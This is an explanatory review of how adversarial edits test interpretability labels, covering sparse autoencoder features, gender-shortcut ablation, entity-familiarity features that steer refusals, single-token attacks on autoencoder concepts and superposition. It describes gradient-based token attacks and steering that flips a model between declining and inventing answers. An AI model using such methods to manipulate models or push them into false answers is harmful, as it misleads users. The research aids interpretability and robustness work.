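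A search can also find mistakes without describing any component. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, 2024) guided an image generator to maximise a difference in the predicted probability of a class, and found systematic failures of CLIP as an ImageNet classifier. This search optimises for mistakes directly, so it may well find more of them than a list of 25 words does. But the word list predicts which objects will cause a mistake before any image is generated.

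## Editing text by the features of a sparse autoencoder

When one neuron in CLIP pushes the model's output towards both yachts and convertibles, it is hard to tell which meaning misled the model. Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to split a layer's activations into features with fewer meanings, and label each feature, for example "female pronouns". They can then use the label to choose an edit, such as adding "she" to a text where gender shouldn't matter, and check whether the model's answer changes.

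Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, came close to this experiment with a classifier that sorts biographies into professors and nurses. They found that it relied heavily on gender, and they could tell from the features' labels which ones were responsible. But they corrected the classifier by ablating those features and did not edit the biographies.

### Encoder, decoder and training loss

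A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a vector of activations for each token in each layer. Call one of these vectors *x*. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, write the autoencoder as an encoder and a decoder:

*f*(*x*) = σ(*W*_enc *x* + *b*_enc)

*x̂* = *W*_dec *f*(*x*) + *b*_dec

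- *f*(*x*) lists the activations of all the features. It is much longer than *x*. Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many features as *x* has numbers.
- *W*_enc is a matrix with one row per feature, and *b*_enc adds a constant to each result.
- σ sets low values to zero, so that most features are inactive on any given token. The simplest choice, ReLU, sets negative values to zero.
- *W*_dec has one column per feature, which is that feature's direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by the feature's activation, adds them up and adds the constant vector *b*_dec.
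- *x̂* is the resulting approximation of *x*.

Training adjusts the two matrices and the two constant vectors to minimise

*L*(*x*) = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖₂² + λ‖*f*(*x*)‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the approximation. The second is the sum of the feature activations, multiplied by a number λ that sets how strongly training favours few active features.

He and colleagues used a newer version, JumpReLU. It gives each feature its own threshold θ, and σ(*z*) equals *z* above the threshold and 0 below it. The penalty becomes λ‖*f*(*x*)‖₀, which is λ times the number of active features, however active they are. Activating a feature then lowers the loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than λ. With λ = 1, a feature that would reduce the error by 0.6 should stay inactive, so a property that the model represents only weakly may not show up in the features. For one small model, He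 and colleagues aimed for 80 or 160 active features per token, from dictionaries of about 16,000 or 65,000 features.

Training rewards only a good approximation of *x* with few features, so whether those features match anything a person would name is an empirical question. The approximation also leaves a remainder, which accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in *x* in the autoencoders that Marks and colleagues trained for Pythia-70M, a very small language model. An edit to a text can change the model's answer through this unlabeled remainder.

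### Labels and contributions

To label a feature, researchers usually run a large collection of text through the model and describe what the passages that activate the feature most have in common. Marks and colleagues also looked at which output tokens became more or less likely when they ablated the feature. The passages are evidence about the input link and the output tokens about the output link. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the two can differ, so both kinds of evidence are useful.

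A model may have hundreds of thousands of features, so the next step is to find the ones that matter for a given answer. Let *m* be a number computed from the model's output, such as the score for "nurse" minus the score for "professor", and let *a* be a feature's activation. The effect of ablating the feature is

IE = *m*(*x* | do(*a* = 0)) − *m*(*x*)

where *x* is now the whole input text, and "do" means setting the activation to 0 by hand and recomputing everything that depends on it. Doing this separately for every feature takes too long, so Marks and colleagues used the same kind of linear estimate as the activation atlas:

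IE ≈ −*a* · ∂*m*/∂*a*

Suppose *a* is 4 and *m* rises by 0.5 for each unit of *a*. Ablating the feature should then lower *m* by 2. If *m* was 1.5, it falls to −0.5, and the answer changes from "nurse" to "professor". This estimate was accurate for most features but too low in the earliest layers, so the rate of change was computed at ten points between 0 and *a* instead of only at *a*.

For someone who wants to edit a text, this version has a drawback. If a feature is inactive on the original text, *a* is 0 and so is the estimate, however strongly the feature would affect the answer if an added word activated it. Marks and colleagues also give a version for pairs of texts:

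IE ≈ ∂*m*/∂*a* · (*a*_edited − *a*_original)

They used the formula to study grammar, with pairs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", after which the model should predict "is" and "are" respectively. The formula estimates how much each feature contributed to the difference between the two outputs. On these tasks, fewer than 100 features and remainder terms explained most of the model's performance, while explaining half of it took around 1,500 neurons. If the same holds for biographies, a researcher could read the labels of all the features that matter, which would be impractical with neurons.

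### From a label to a test sentence

With a label and an estimated contribution, a researcher can test the biography classifier as follows:

1. Choose a feature that contributes a lot to the answer, although its label names something that should not matter, such as the person's gender.
2. Take a biography that the classifier gets right, and add or replace words so that it has the labelled property while the profession stays the same.
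3. Measure the feature's activation on both versions.
4. Compare the classifier's answers.
5. Repeat this with control words in the same place.

For example, the original might be "He teaches medieval history and has written two books", and the edited version "She teaches medieval history and has written two books". The right answer to both is "professor", so the result is easier to judge than that of Mu and Andreas's attack, in which adding "nobody" to a sentence also changed the right answer.

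If the feature's activation rises from 0 to 4 and the answer becomes "nurse", the result fits both the label and the expected effect. If the activation rises but the answer stays the same, the result still fits the label, but the feature is too weak to change this answer. If the answer changes while the activation stays at 0, the word "she" misled the classifier without activating this feature. A researcher who looked only at the answers would have counted this last case as a success for the label.

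The control depends on the edit. If the researcher adds "She lives in Leeds" to a biography without pronouns, the obvious control is "He lives in Leeds", which adds the same information and the same number of words.

### Professors and nurses

Marks and colleagues built their classifier on Pythia-70M and trained it only on male professors and female nurses, so it could classify every training example correctly from gender alone. They tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

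The circuit behind the classifier's answers contained 67 features. The researchers inspected each one and ablated the 55 they judged irrelevant to the profession, including features that promote female-associated language in biographies of women. They call this method SHIFT. Joseph and colleagues later did something similar in CLIP by suppressing features for written text.

| Classifier | Profession correct | Answer matches gender | Profession correct in the worst group |
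|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features ablated | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features ablated, then more training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons ablated | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on all four groups | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The third column shows how often the answer was "professor" for a man or "nurse" for a woman. A classifier that ignored gender would score about 50%.

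Since the four groups are the same size, the first two columns of figures also show the classifier's accuracy when gender fitted the training pattern and when it didn't. The original classifier was right about 99% of the time for male professors and female nurses, but only about 25% of the time for female professors and male nurses. After the ablation, it was right about 93% of the time for the first pair and 85% for the second.

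Based on these figures, if gendered words explain the whole gap, swapping them in 100 biographies of male professors and female nurses should cause about 75 more errors in the original classifier and only about 8 more in the ablated one. The real numbers could well be lower, because biographies of male and female professors may differ in other ways, such as the subjects the professors teach. Editing the text would isolate the effect of the gendered words, which neither the ablation nor the comparison between groups can do.

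The ablation is still good evidence that the feature labels were useful. For comparison, the researchers used the gender labels of the test data to pick the 55 features that contributed most to gender. Ablating those gave the same 88.5% accuracy but only 62.9% in the worst group, so choosing features by reading their labels worked at least as well as choosing them with the gender labels. The researchers also used the test data to help choose the neurons in the table, because almost none of the neurons made sense to them.

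However, the researchers had built the gender shortcut into the training data, so they knew what to look for. Someone inspecting 67 features of an unfamiliar classifier might not recognise an irrelevant one so easily.

### Familiar names

Some features appear to respond to whether the model recognises a name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity "known" if the model got at least two facts right and "unknown" if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. For each SAE feature they then computed a score:

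*s* = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it

They looked for the feature with the highest minimum score across the four entity types, to avoid picking one that was only for famous basketball players. Reversing the score gave them a feature for unknown entities.

In their examples, a tiny text edit, such as changing "Michael Jordan" to "Michael Joordan", switches the active feature from the known-entity feature to the unknown-entity feature. Changing "12 Angry Men" to "20 Angry Men", or "Yellow Submarine" to "Turquoise Submarine", has the same effect. A few chosen examples are weak evidence, but the researchers also tested 283 song titles from after the models' knowledge cutoff. As expected, these activated the unknown-entity feature more often and the known-entity feature less often.

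To study the output link, the researchers used steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the model's activations. They asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the unknown-entity direction made it decline to answer almost every time. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals only slightly. Altering the model's weights so that no part of it could add to its activations along the unknown-entity direction reduced refusals much more. In one example, the model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, an invented player, but made up an answer to the same question after the researchers added the known-entity direction.

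*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Circuits that distinguish familiar from unfamiliar entities determine whether the model answers a question or declines to, and it can give false answers when these circuits misfire. According to a reader's review of the paper, the model declines by default, and known-entity features suppress this default. For instance, the name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy might be familiar enough to suppress it even when the model lacks the fact in question.

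This suggests another edit, which changes only the name in a question that the model almost certainly can't answer. For example, the question could ask for the name of LeBron James's first dentist, and then Wilson Brown's. The right response to both is to decline. If the account is correct, the model should give a confident false answer more often for the familiar name, and the activations of the two features on the name's last token should differ between the prompts. In the Gemma results, removing the unknown-entity direction had more effect than adding the known-entity one, so a familiar name may cause false answers mainly by leaving the unknown-entity feature inactive.

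Ferrando and colleagues produced their false answers by steering, which supports this prediction only indirectly. They added vectors around twice as long as the activation vector, and no name is likely to have an effect that large. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) gives another reason for caution. Duan steered 300 features in each of four models and found that the same intervention can push the output in different directions in different contexts, and can disturb unrelated features.

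Models may also represent doubt about a fact separately from whether they recognise the name. In another chat model, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature whose activation just before the answer distinguished right answers from wrong ones with a score of 73.2, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. In ordinary text, the feature is active on phrases such as "remains under investigation". A model that used this feature well could decline the question about LeBron James's dentist despite recognising his name.

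*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) examines whether a familiarity signal also indicates how reliable the answers are. It compares well-known, obscure and invented names in four Polish models. Adding obscure names to the dentist test would be useful, because an invented name differs from a famous one in more than familiarity.

The LessWrong post *Entity recognition as a selective modulator of in context* also reports some early evidence from changing only the text. In an exploratory experiment, Llama 3.1 put isolation or quarantine at the top of its list of public health measures when the prompt named Mary Mallon, the cook known as Typhoid Mary, regardless of the laboratory results it included. So a familiar name can outweigh the evidence a model is given. Showing that this happens through a known-entity feature would require measuring that feature with and without the name.

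### One changed token

All of these edits assume that a feature responds to what its label names and only weakly to anything else. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested how easily changing a single token can violate this assumption.

They used Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with existing autoencoders, and four datasets of short texts. For each combination they chose 200 pairs of unrelated texts, such as a business headline and a sports headline. They compared texts by their overlap:

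overlap = |*I*ₖ(*z*₁) ∩ *I*ₖ(*z*₂)| / *k*

Here *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the feature activations for the two texts, *I*ₖ is the set of the *k* most active features, and *k* is the number of features active on the target text. If 100 features are active on the sports headline and 25 of them are among the top 100 for the business headline, the overlap is 25%. All pairs started with an overlap below 30%, or below 35% for the smallest model.

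The researchers then ran a gradient-based search for one replacement token. They repeated this for each position in the text and for a token added at the end, then averaged the results. The figures therefore describe a typical position, but an attacker could choose the most effective one.

One new token could nearly double a text's feature overlap with an unrelated text. Edits meant to make the features as different as possible from those of the original reduced the overlap with the original to between 20% and 30%. The researchers also targeted individual features, five for each text, and could switch more than 60% of them on or off as intended. They succeeded about 90% of the time when trying to switch a feature off. The main failures were in switching on the features with the lowest activations, probably because many of them never activate on any text.

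Switching a feature on doesn't always count against its label. If the search activates a sports feature by inserting "football" into a business headline, the label is right. The averages don't separate these cases from those where the inserted token has nothing to do with sport. Switching a feature off is harder to reconcile with a correct label. In a text of 15 tokens, perhaps two carry the property that the label names. An average success rate of 90% is only possible if the attack usually also works when it changes one of the other tokens and leaves those two in place.

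The researchers then checked whether the model still represented the general subject of the altered texts. They trained linear probes on the model's activations to recognise one property per dataset, such as whether a headline is about business. All the probes were at least 90% accurate on the original texts. On 600 altered texts per probe, the share the probe missed rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points, and by 1 point or less in seven of the twelve combinations of model and dataset.

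Li and colleagues conclude that the attack changes the SAE's features without notably affecting the model's activations, which goes somewhat further than the probes can show. The encoder computes the features only from the activations, so the features can't change unless the activations do. A probe measures one broad property, and the activations may have changed in many ways that don't affect it. The researchers also had the models summarise the original and altered texts. They read the summaries by hand and found that the inserted tokens rarely appeared, but they give no count, so the evidence that the outputs barely change is weaker than the evidence that the features change.

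The encoder can also turn a small change into a large one. With a threshold of 1, a feature drops from 1.05 to 0 when its value before the threshold falls to 0.95. In a Top-K autoencoder, the type used for Llama 3, only the *K* highest values stay active, so a feature can drop out simply because another feature's value rises above its own. This probably explains part of the change in overlap, but it is a less convincing explanation for the features that the researchers deliberately switched off, since these had been highly active on the original texts.

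Ordinary edits had a milder effect. Li and colleagues had a language model write 50 versions of each text with one word replaced by a synonym:

| Model | Features in the dictionary | Overlap with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 16,000 | 73.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 65,000 | 70.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16,000 | 71.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 131,000 | 68.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 66.2% |

About 30% of the most active features changed, although the meaning hardly did. But no synonym switched off any of the highly active features the researchers had selected. Someone who edits a biography with ordinary words can therefore expect a strong feature to stay fairly stable, even while many weaker ones turn on and off.

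Where the researchers read the features may matter too. They appended "The previous sentence is about" to each text and read the features at the end. A feature for sport could be inactive there but active on the word "football". For the pronoun test, it would be better to measure the feature on the pronoun and the tokens after it.

### What this does to the input link

A label such as "female pronouns" implies that text with female pronouns activates the feature and that other text doesn't. Researchers derive the label from ordinary text, so it describes how the feature behaves on such text. The attacks that switched features off are strong evidence that a feature can stay inactive on unusual text that has the labeled property. The evidence that a feature can activate on text without the property is weaker, because some inserted tokens may have had it.

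A failed edit is therefore ambiguous. If "she" leaves the feature inactive, the label may be wrong, or another word in the sentence may have suppressed the feature. Trying the same pronoun in fifty different biographies would help distinguish these explanations, because a suppressing word is unlikely to occur in most of them.

Large dictionaries may make the problem worse. In the table, overlap was lower for the larger dictionary in both Gemma models, though only by about 3 percentage points. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, found a similar tendency in vision models. They matched features to concepts that people had annotated, then changed specific attributes to check the matches. Features from larger dictionaries could follow these changes less well. This may be because a larger dictionary splits a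 broad feature into narrower ones that can take over some of its activity, a possibility He and colleagues discuss for their own autoencoders. A feature labelled "female pronouns" might then be inactive on "herself" because another feature covers that word.

A successful edit may also have worked through other features, since even substituting a synonym changes about 30% of the most active ones. The formula for pairs of texts estimates each feature's share of the change, as well as the remainder's. If the gender feature accounted for most of the shift towards "nurse", and ablating it in the edited biography restored the answer "professor", it would be reasonable to conclude that the edit worked through that feature.

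## What a working attack shows about the interpretation

Suppose a researcher adds "she" to a biography, a feature labelled "female pronouns" becomes active, and the classifier's answer changes from "professor" to "nurse". This looks like confirmation of the label, but the interpretation behind the edit makes several claims, and each needs its own test:

1. The property activates the unit. The researcher records the unit's activation on inputs with and without the property, including the altered input itself.
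2. Little else activates the unit. The researcher takes a wide sample of inputs, without using the description to choose them, and checks what the active ones contain.
3. The unit affects the output. The researcher ablates the unit, or sets it to another value, and checks whether the answer changes.
4. This attack works through this unit. The researcher repeats the attack with the unit ablated.
5. The pattern holds on new inputs. The researcher fixes a set of test inputs in advance, tries the attack on all of them and counts the failures.

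Any of these can be true while others are false. For example, the pixel-level attack on the ski resort activated units for beds even though the picture contained no bed. An attack that works on 1,000 new photographs may show a reliable weakness in the network without showing which unit is responsible.

### What the seven cases measured

| Case | Activation on the altered input | Wide sampling | Ablation | Attack repeated without the unit | Fixed test set |
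|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball and whale | no | no | no, only a linear estimate | no | yes, 1,000 photographs |
| Blue water and "nobody" | no, only on dataset examples | partly, through IoU | no, only class weights | no | no |
| "$$$" in CLIP | no, only on dataset images and drawn words | only for a few other neurons | no, but researchers raised some emotion neurons | no | yes, 1,000 photographs |
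| Traffic light and SNAFUE | no description of a unit | – | – | – | no |
| Planted trojans | no description of a unit | – | – | – | yes, for the planted triggers |
| Horse and car in CLIP | no, only on dataset images | no | yes, but for a whole layer at once | no | yes, 100 pictures in each of three runs |
| Gendered biographies | no edited texts | no | yes, for 55 features | no edited texts | yes, but without edits |

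Most of the cases have some kind of test set, but none includes the experiment that would connect the attack to the unit. The later work on CLIP's attention heads for written text comes closest, but it tested the heads and not the neurons.

The gap is a little surprising, because repeating an attack with one unit ablated should be easier than finding the attack. Perhaps the researchers mostly saw their attacks as demonstrations. Mu and Andreas, for example, presented theirs as a way for users to change a model's behaviour predictably, which doesn't require the change to go through a particular unit.

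### How much one success should count

A hypothetical example shows why the missing experiment matters. Suppose a researcher thinks an interpretation is as likely to be right as wrong, and the attack has a 60% chance of success if the interpretation is right and a 50% chance if it is wrong. The attack can often succeed even when the interpretation is wrong because researchers tend to choose promising objects and photographs that the network nearly misclassifies anyway.

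By Bayes' rule, a result multiplies the odds by the ratio of its probabilities under the two hypotheses. The odds were 1 to 1, and a successful attack multiplies them by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, so the probability that the interpretation is right rises from 50% to 1.2/2.2, or about 55%.

The researcher then ablates the unit and repeats the attack, which now fails. Suppose this failure has a probability of 80% if the interpretation is right and 10% if it is wrong. The odds that the interpretation is right rise from 1.2 to 1.2 × 8 = 9.6, or a probability of about 91%. The ablation is much stronger evidence than the original success because its result depends much more on whether the interpretation is right.

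Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the results are independent once we know whether the interpretation is right, so the success of the original attack must not change the 80% or the 10%. Ablating the unit is only useful after an attack has worked, so it is safest to estimate both numbers for successful attacks only.

Counting similar successes separately violates the same assumption. If an attack succeeds on ten photographs but the interpretation is wrong, whatever else makes the attack work probably applies to all ten. The nine successes after the first therefore show that the attack is reliable but add little evidence about the unit. Treating all ten as independent would multiply the odds by 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, and raise the probability to 86%, which would overstate the evidence.

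The 10% may also be too low, because an ablation can stop an attack that never used the unit. In the toy classifier with units for fur and wheels, add a road unit with activation *r*:

- dog score = 2*f* − 1*w*
- car score = −1*f* + 3*w* + 2*r*

A photograph of a dog beside a bicycle gives *f* = 3, *w* = 1 and *r* = 0, so the model answers "dog", by 5 to 0. Pasting an object into the photograph raises *r* to 3 and leaves *w* unchanged. This raises the car score to 6 and changes the answer to "car". If the researcher ablates the wheel unit, the answer returns to "dog", by 6 to 3, even though the object did not affect that unit.

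If this happened with 40% of wrong interpretations, the ablation would only double the odds, and the final probability would be about 71%. A better experiment would return the unit to its value on the original photograph. Here *w* would stay at 1, the answer would still be "car", and the researcher would learn that the wheel unit didn't transmit the attack.

An ablation can also fail to stop an attack that did use the unit, because other units may carry the same property or later layers may compensate. Ablating a group of similar units would help check for this.

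### Other reasons why an attack can work

The simplest alternative explanation for an attack's success is that the patch resembles the target class, as the coloured circles may resemble a fly's eyes. If so, the attack is little evidence of an unexpected feature. A researcher can check by removing whatever the patch shares with the target class and testing the attack again.

The mistake may also come from a bias in the training data that many units encode, as may have happened with the blue water that misled four networks. The description of one such unit may be right, but ablating that unit should have little effect on the mistake.

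A less obvious explanation is interference between features in superposition. Their directions overlap, so activating one feature also changes what the network reads along the directions of others. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the value that the network reads for feature *j* as

**v**ⱼᵀ**h** = *a*ⱼ + Σ *a*ᵢ (**v**ⱼᵀ**v**ᵢ), summed over all other features *i*

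Here **h** is the layer's activation vector, *a*ⱼ is the feature's own activation and **v**ⱼ is its direction. Suppose a pasted object activates twelve features by 1 each, and each has an overlap of 0.2 with the wheel direction. The wheel reading rises by 2.4, although nothing in the picture looks like a wheel. In the original toy classifier, that would raise *w* from 0.2 to 2.6, enough to change the classification from dog to car.

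#### Evidence for interference

Stevinson and colleagues began with an artificial task in which they could calculate the right answer after any change to the input. Each input contained separate evidence for several classes, and the right answer was the class with the most evidence. A small network compressed the input into fewer numbers than there were classes, which forced the class directions to overlap. The most effective small change from class *j* to class *k* is then

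**δ** ∝ **W**ₑᵀ(**w**ₖ − **w**ⱼ)

where **W**ₑ is the matrix that compresses the input and **w**ⱼ and **w**ₖ are the weights that give the two class scores.

The changes that a gradient search found closely matched this prediction. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 with 6 classes compressed into 2 numbers and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 numbers, while random directions gave about 0. When the network had as many numbers as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the right answer.

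The evidence from image classifiers is more mixed. In one example, an attack that made the classifier label a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". Stevinson and colleagues tested whether the overlap between class weights predicts such side effects. The correlation was 0.89 when ten classes were compressed into 2 numbers, but only 0.16 with 10 numbers. The more compressed network was also much less accurate on normal images, at 58.7% compared with 89.3%.

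Networks can also become compressed without a narrow layer. In one experiment, stronger weight decay, a common training technique that keeps weights small, reduced the effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. So interference could matter in ordinary networks, though how much probably varies a lot. The researchers claim that interference is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, but not that it is necessary.

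Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and treat superposition as a plausible main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to reconstruct 100 features from 20 hidden units. Networks that packed in more features were generally easier to attack, except when features came in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Training on adversarial inputs then reduced how many features the networks packed in.

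Gorton and Lewis had to rely on indirect evidence for a real network, a ResNet-18. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the network's activations more accurately when it had been adversarially trained, which the researchers take as a sign of less superposition. In the last of the network's four stages, a strong gradient attack also raised the average number of active autoencoder features from 126 to 351, but a weaker one-step attack raised it only to 128.

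The increase is consistent with an attack that works by activating many interfering features, but an attack could also activate many features for other reasons. Gorton and Lewis had no way to change the superposition in a real network and see whether its robustness changed, so they acknowledge that they can't say how much of the vulnerability superposition causes.

#### What interference would mean for a pasted object

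Both papers studied small, optimised changes to the input, so applying their results to a baseball or an igloo is speculative. But if interference is involved, the baseball attack might work because the network's features for balls and sharks overlap, rather than because the network confuses stitching with teeth.

An ablation couldn't distinguish these accounts, because the detector would be active and necessary in both. The 91% in the worked example is therefore too high if the interpretation includes why the object activates the unit. To test that explanation, the researcher has to vary the object. If a plain white ball worked as well as a baseball, and red stitching on a piece of cloth did nothing, the overlap account would become more plausible.

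Transfer to other networks doesn't show why an attack works. In the artificial task, 5% of attacks transferred between networks when the training data left the directions free to vary, and 98% did when correlations in the data forced the directions into nearly the same arrangement. Blue water could fool four networks because their dataset was biased, or because the dataset led them to similar overlaps. These may be two descriptions of the same cause, since the data shapes the overlaps.

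### Testing descriptions on chosen inputs

Researchers can test claims about what activates a unit without attacking the model. Huang and colleagues did this for descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. They chose 300 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8 out of 1 on the original researchers' measure. For each neuron, they had another model write sentences containing words that fit the description, and they separately searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron.

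The neurons were active on only 64% of the cases that fit their descriptions, and only 50% of the cases that activated them fit the descriptions. The neuron for "days of the week", for example, was active on Wednesday but not on Thursday. The descriptions do contain information, because random pairs of neurons and descriptions did far worse. But an attacker who relied on a description would often choose a word that leaves the neuron inactive.

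The original score could miss such errors because GPT-4 predicted a neuron's activations on only ten excerpts, five with the highest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose the description is "the years 2000 and 2001", but the neuron responds only to "2000". If 1 in 1,000 excerpts contains "2001", the five random excerpts have only about a 0.5% chance of exposing the mistake. Among the 300 neurons, the original score had a correlation of −0.1 with accuracy on the new test.

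To test the output link, Huang and colleagues used prompts such as "The year after 2023 is". They replaced a neuron's activation with its value on the same sentence about 2000 and checked whether the model answered "2001". The test of the toy classifier needed this kind of intervention, which gives a unit the value it has on a real input instead of zero. In most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions had no more effect than random ones. Neurons chosen because their activations closely followed the relevant words had a much larger effect. They found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough.

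#### Generated images

For vision models, it's hard to find photographs that show one property and nothing else related to it. *CoSy* therefore gives the description to an image generator and compares the unit's activations on the generated pictures with those on ordinary photographs. One of its scores is

AUC = share of pairs in which the generated picture activates the unit more than the ordinary photograph does

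A score of 1 means every generated picture activates the unit more than every ordinary photograph, and a useless description should score 0.5. The researchers checked the method on output units, for which the class name is the right description. Correct names scored 0.98 or 0.99 on average, and random names scored between 0.44 and 0.49.

They then tested three ways of writing descriptions, using 50 units from the second-to-last layer of each of several networks. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, INVERT scored 0.96, CLIP-Dissect 0.95 and MILAN 0.44. MILAN often produces descriptions such as "white areas", which an image generator may not be able to draw properly, so its low score may be partly unfair. All the methods did worse in earlier layers.

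*LINE* (2026), a newer method for describing units in vision models, still uses this test. It explicitly assumes that if a label is accurate, pictures of what it describes should activate the unit significantly more than random photographs do. This is a fair test of whether the labelled property activates the unit, but it provides little evidence about whether anything else does.

A unit might respond equally to cats and cars but be described only as "cats". If 5% of the ordinary photographs show cars, and cat photographs activate the unit more strongly than car photographs half the time and more strongly than the rest every time, the AUC is 0.975. The description looks nearly perfect, although it omits cars, which an attacker would want to know about.

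#### Scores for separate claims

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, avoid combining everything into one score. They evaluate descriptions of language-model features in four ways:

- **Clarity.** A language model writes texts from the description. The score is high if they activate the feature more than random texts do.
- **Responsiveness.** The language model rates how strongly ordinary texts express the described concept. The score is high if those that clearly express it activate the feature more than those that don't.
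- **Purity.** Using the same ratings, this score is high if few texts without the concept activate the feature strongly.
- **Faithfulness.** The researchers multiply the feature's activation by different factors and check how much more often the model writes about the concept.

Clarity and responsiveness concern whether the property activates the feature, purity whether little else does, and faithfulness the effect on the output. Faithfulness is

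(max *R* − *R*₀) / (1 − *R*₀), or 0 if *R* never exceeds *R*₀

where *R* is the share of outputs that mention the concept at a given factor, and *R*₀ is the share when the feature is set to zero. If an intervention raises the share from 10% to 25%, the score is 0.15/0.9, or about 0.17.

This is also the average they found for sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B. The table compares 1,000 of these features with 1,000 ordinary neurons from the same layer:

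| Average score | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Responsiveness | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Purity | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Faithfulness | 0.01 | 0.17 |

The descriptions of autoencoder features do better on three of the four measures but worse on clarity, which matters for attacks because an attacker also has to write a text from the description. For example, one feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description is just "belt". Texts about belts don't activate the feature much, even though the word "belt" is always present when it is active.

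The faithfulness scores are low, but the features might still be usable in an attack. The measure counts only increases in how often the model writes about a concept, so it misses features that suppress one. It also doesn't test other effects. For example, a feature for female pronouns could change a classifier's answer to "nurse" without making the model write more pronouns.

The source of a description seems to matter as well. Puri and colleagues tried descriptions based on the words that a feature makes the model more likely to produce. These had a faithfulness of 0.29, compared with 0.21 for descriptions based on the texts that activate the feature most, but their clarity was 0.38 instead of 0.57. An attacker needs both kinds of information to activate the feature and predict what the model will do next.

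#### Feature visualisations

Pictures optimised to activate a unit need similar tests. In the network that Geirhos and colleagues rigged, suppose an attacker trusted a unit's optimised picture of a doughnut and pasted a photograph of a doughnut into an image. The unit would stay inactive, and the attacker could quickly see from its recorded activation that the optimised picture was misleading.

Ordinary networks are less likely to be this misleading, but they also process optimised pictures differently from photographs, so a feature visualisation is best treated as a suggestion of what to try. The baseball was a useful follow-up to the atlas because it came from a natural picture. Recording the detector's activation on it would also have tested the visualisation.

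The images in *CoSy* come from general-purpose generators and aren't optimised to activate the unit. For output units in four networks, activations on these images largely overlapped with those on photographs of the same class and were slightly higher on average. This is reassuring, though similar output activations don't guarantee similar processing in earlier layers.

### Usefulness and correctness

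Casper argues that if a tool helps someone understand a network well enough to exploit it, that is good evidence the tool can be useful. This standard has merit because an attack at least tests a prediction that can fail, while a description can sound convincing even if nobody can use it to predict anything.

However, an attack can work even if the interpretation behind it is wrong. Suppose the network responds to any round white object, but a researcher thinks it responds to stitching. A baseball fools the network either way. The mistake matters when someone tries to correct the network by training it on images of whales with baseballs, because golf balls may still fool it. It also matters when someone uses the interpretation to predict which other objects will fool the network.

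MILAN may be an example of a method that can lead to attacks without being accurate overall. It comes from *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, the source of three of the copy-paste attacks that SNAFUE reproduced, but its descriptions scored close to chance in the *CoSy* tests. These results are compatible if the attacks relied on a few unusually good descriptions. They suggest that a few successful attacks are weak evidence about the accuracy of a method's typical description.

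A working attack doesn't necessarily show that the interpretation tool was useful either, because the attacker might have found the attack without it, as with "trash" and the waste container. Better evidence comes from comparing the tool with other ways of choosing the input, such as comparing words from CLIP's neurons with words chosen by text similarity.

### When an attack fails

A single failed attack is also weak evidence against the interpretation. With the invented numbers above, an attack has a 40% chance of failing if the interpretation is right and a 50% chance if it is wrong, so one failure lowers the probability that the interpretation is right from 50% to about 44%.

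A failed attack is much more informative if the activations are recorded, as in the pronoun test. If a pasted wheel activates the wheel unit too weakly to change the answer, the description of the unit may still be correct, and the researcher can try a larger wheel or a photo in which the dog is less obvious. If the wheel doesn't activate the unit at all, the description is in doubt.

Vague descriptions make failures harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues found that more than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions contained the phrase "related to". If a neuron's description is "mentions of pizza and related food items" and "mozzarella" doesn't activate it, one person may call the description wrong and another may say that mozzarella isn't related closely enough. The attacker should write down which words count before trying any of them.

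Huang and colleagues argue that each failed intervention on a neuron should reduce confidence in its description, even though the neuron may affect a different task. It seems reasonable to treat failed attacks the same way, provided that the researchers report all their attempts.

Suppose researchers try ten independent attacks based on one interpretation, and each has a 60% chance of working if the interpretation is right and a 50% chance if it is wrong. If they report only that at least one attack worked, the report is almost no evidence for the interpretation, because the probability of that result is 99.99% if the interpretation is right and 99.9% if it is wrong. If they report that exactly one worked, the probability that the interpretation is right falls from 50% to about 14%.
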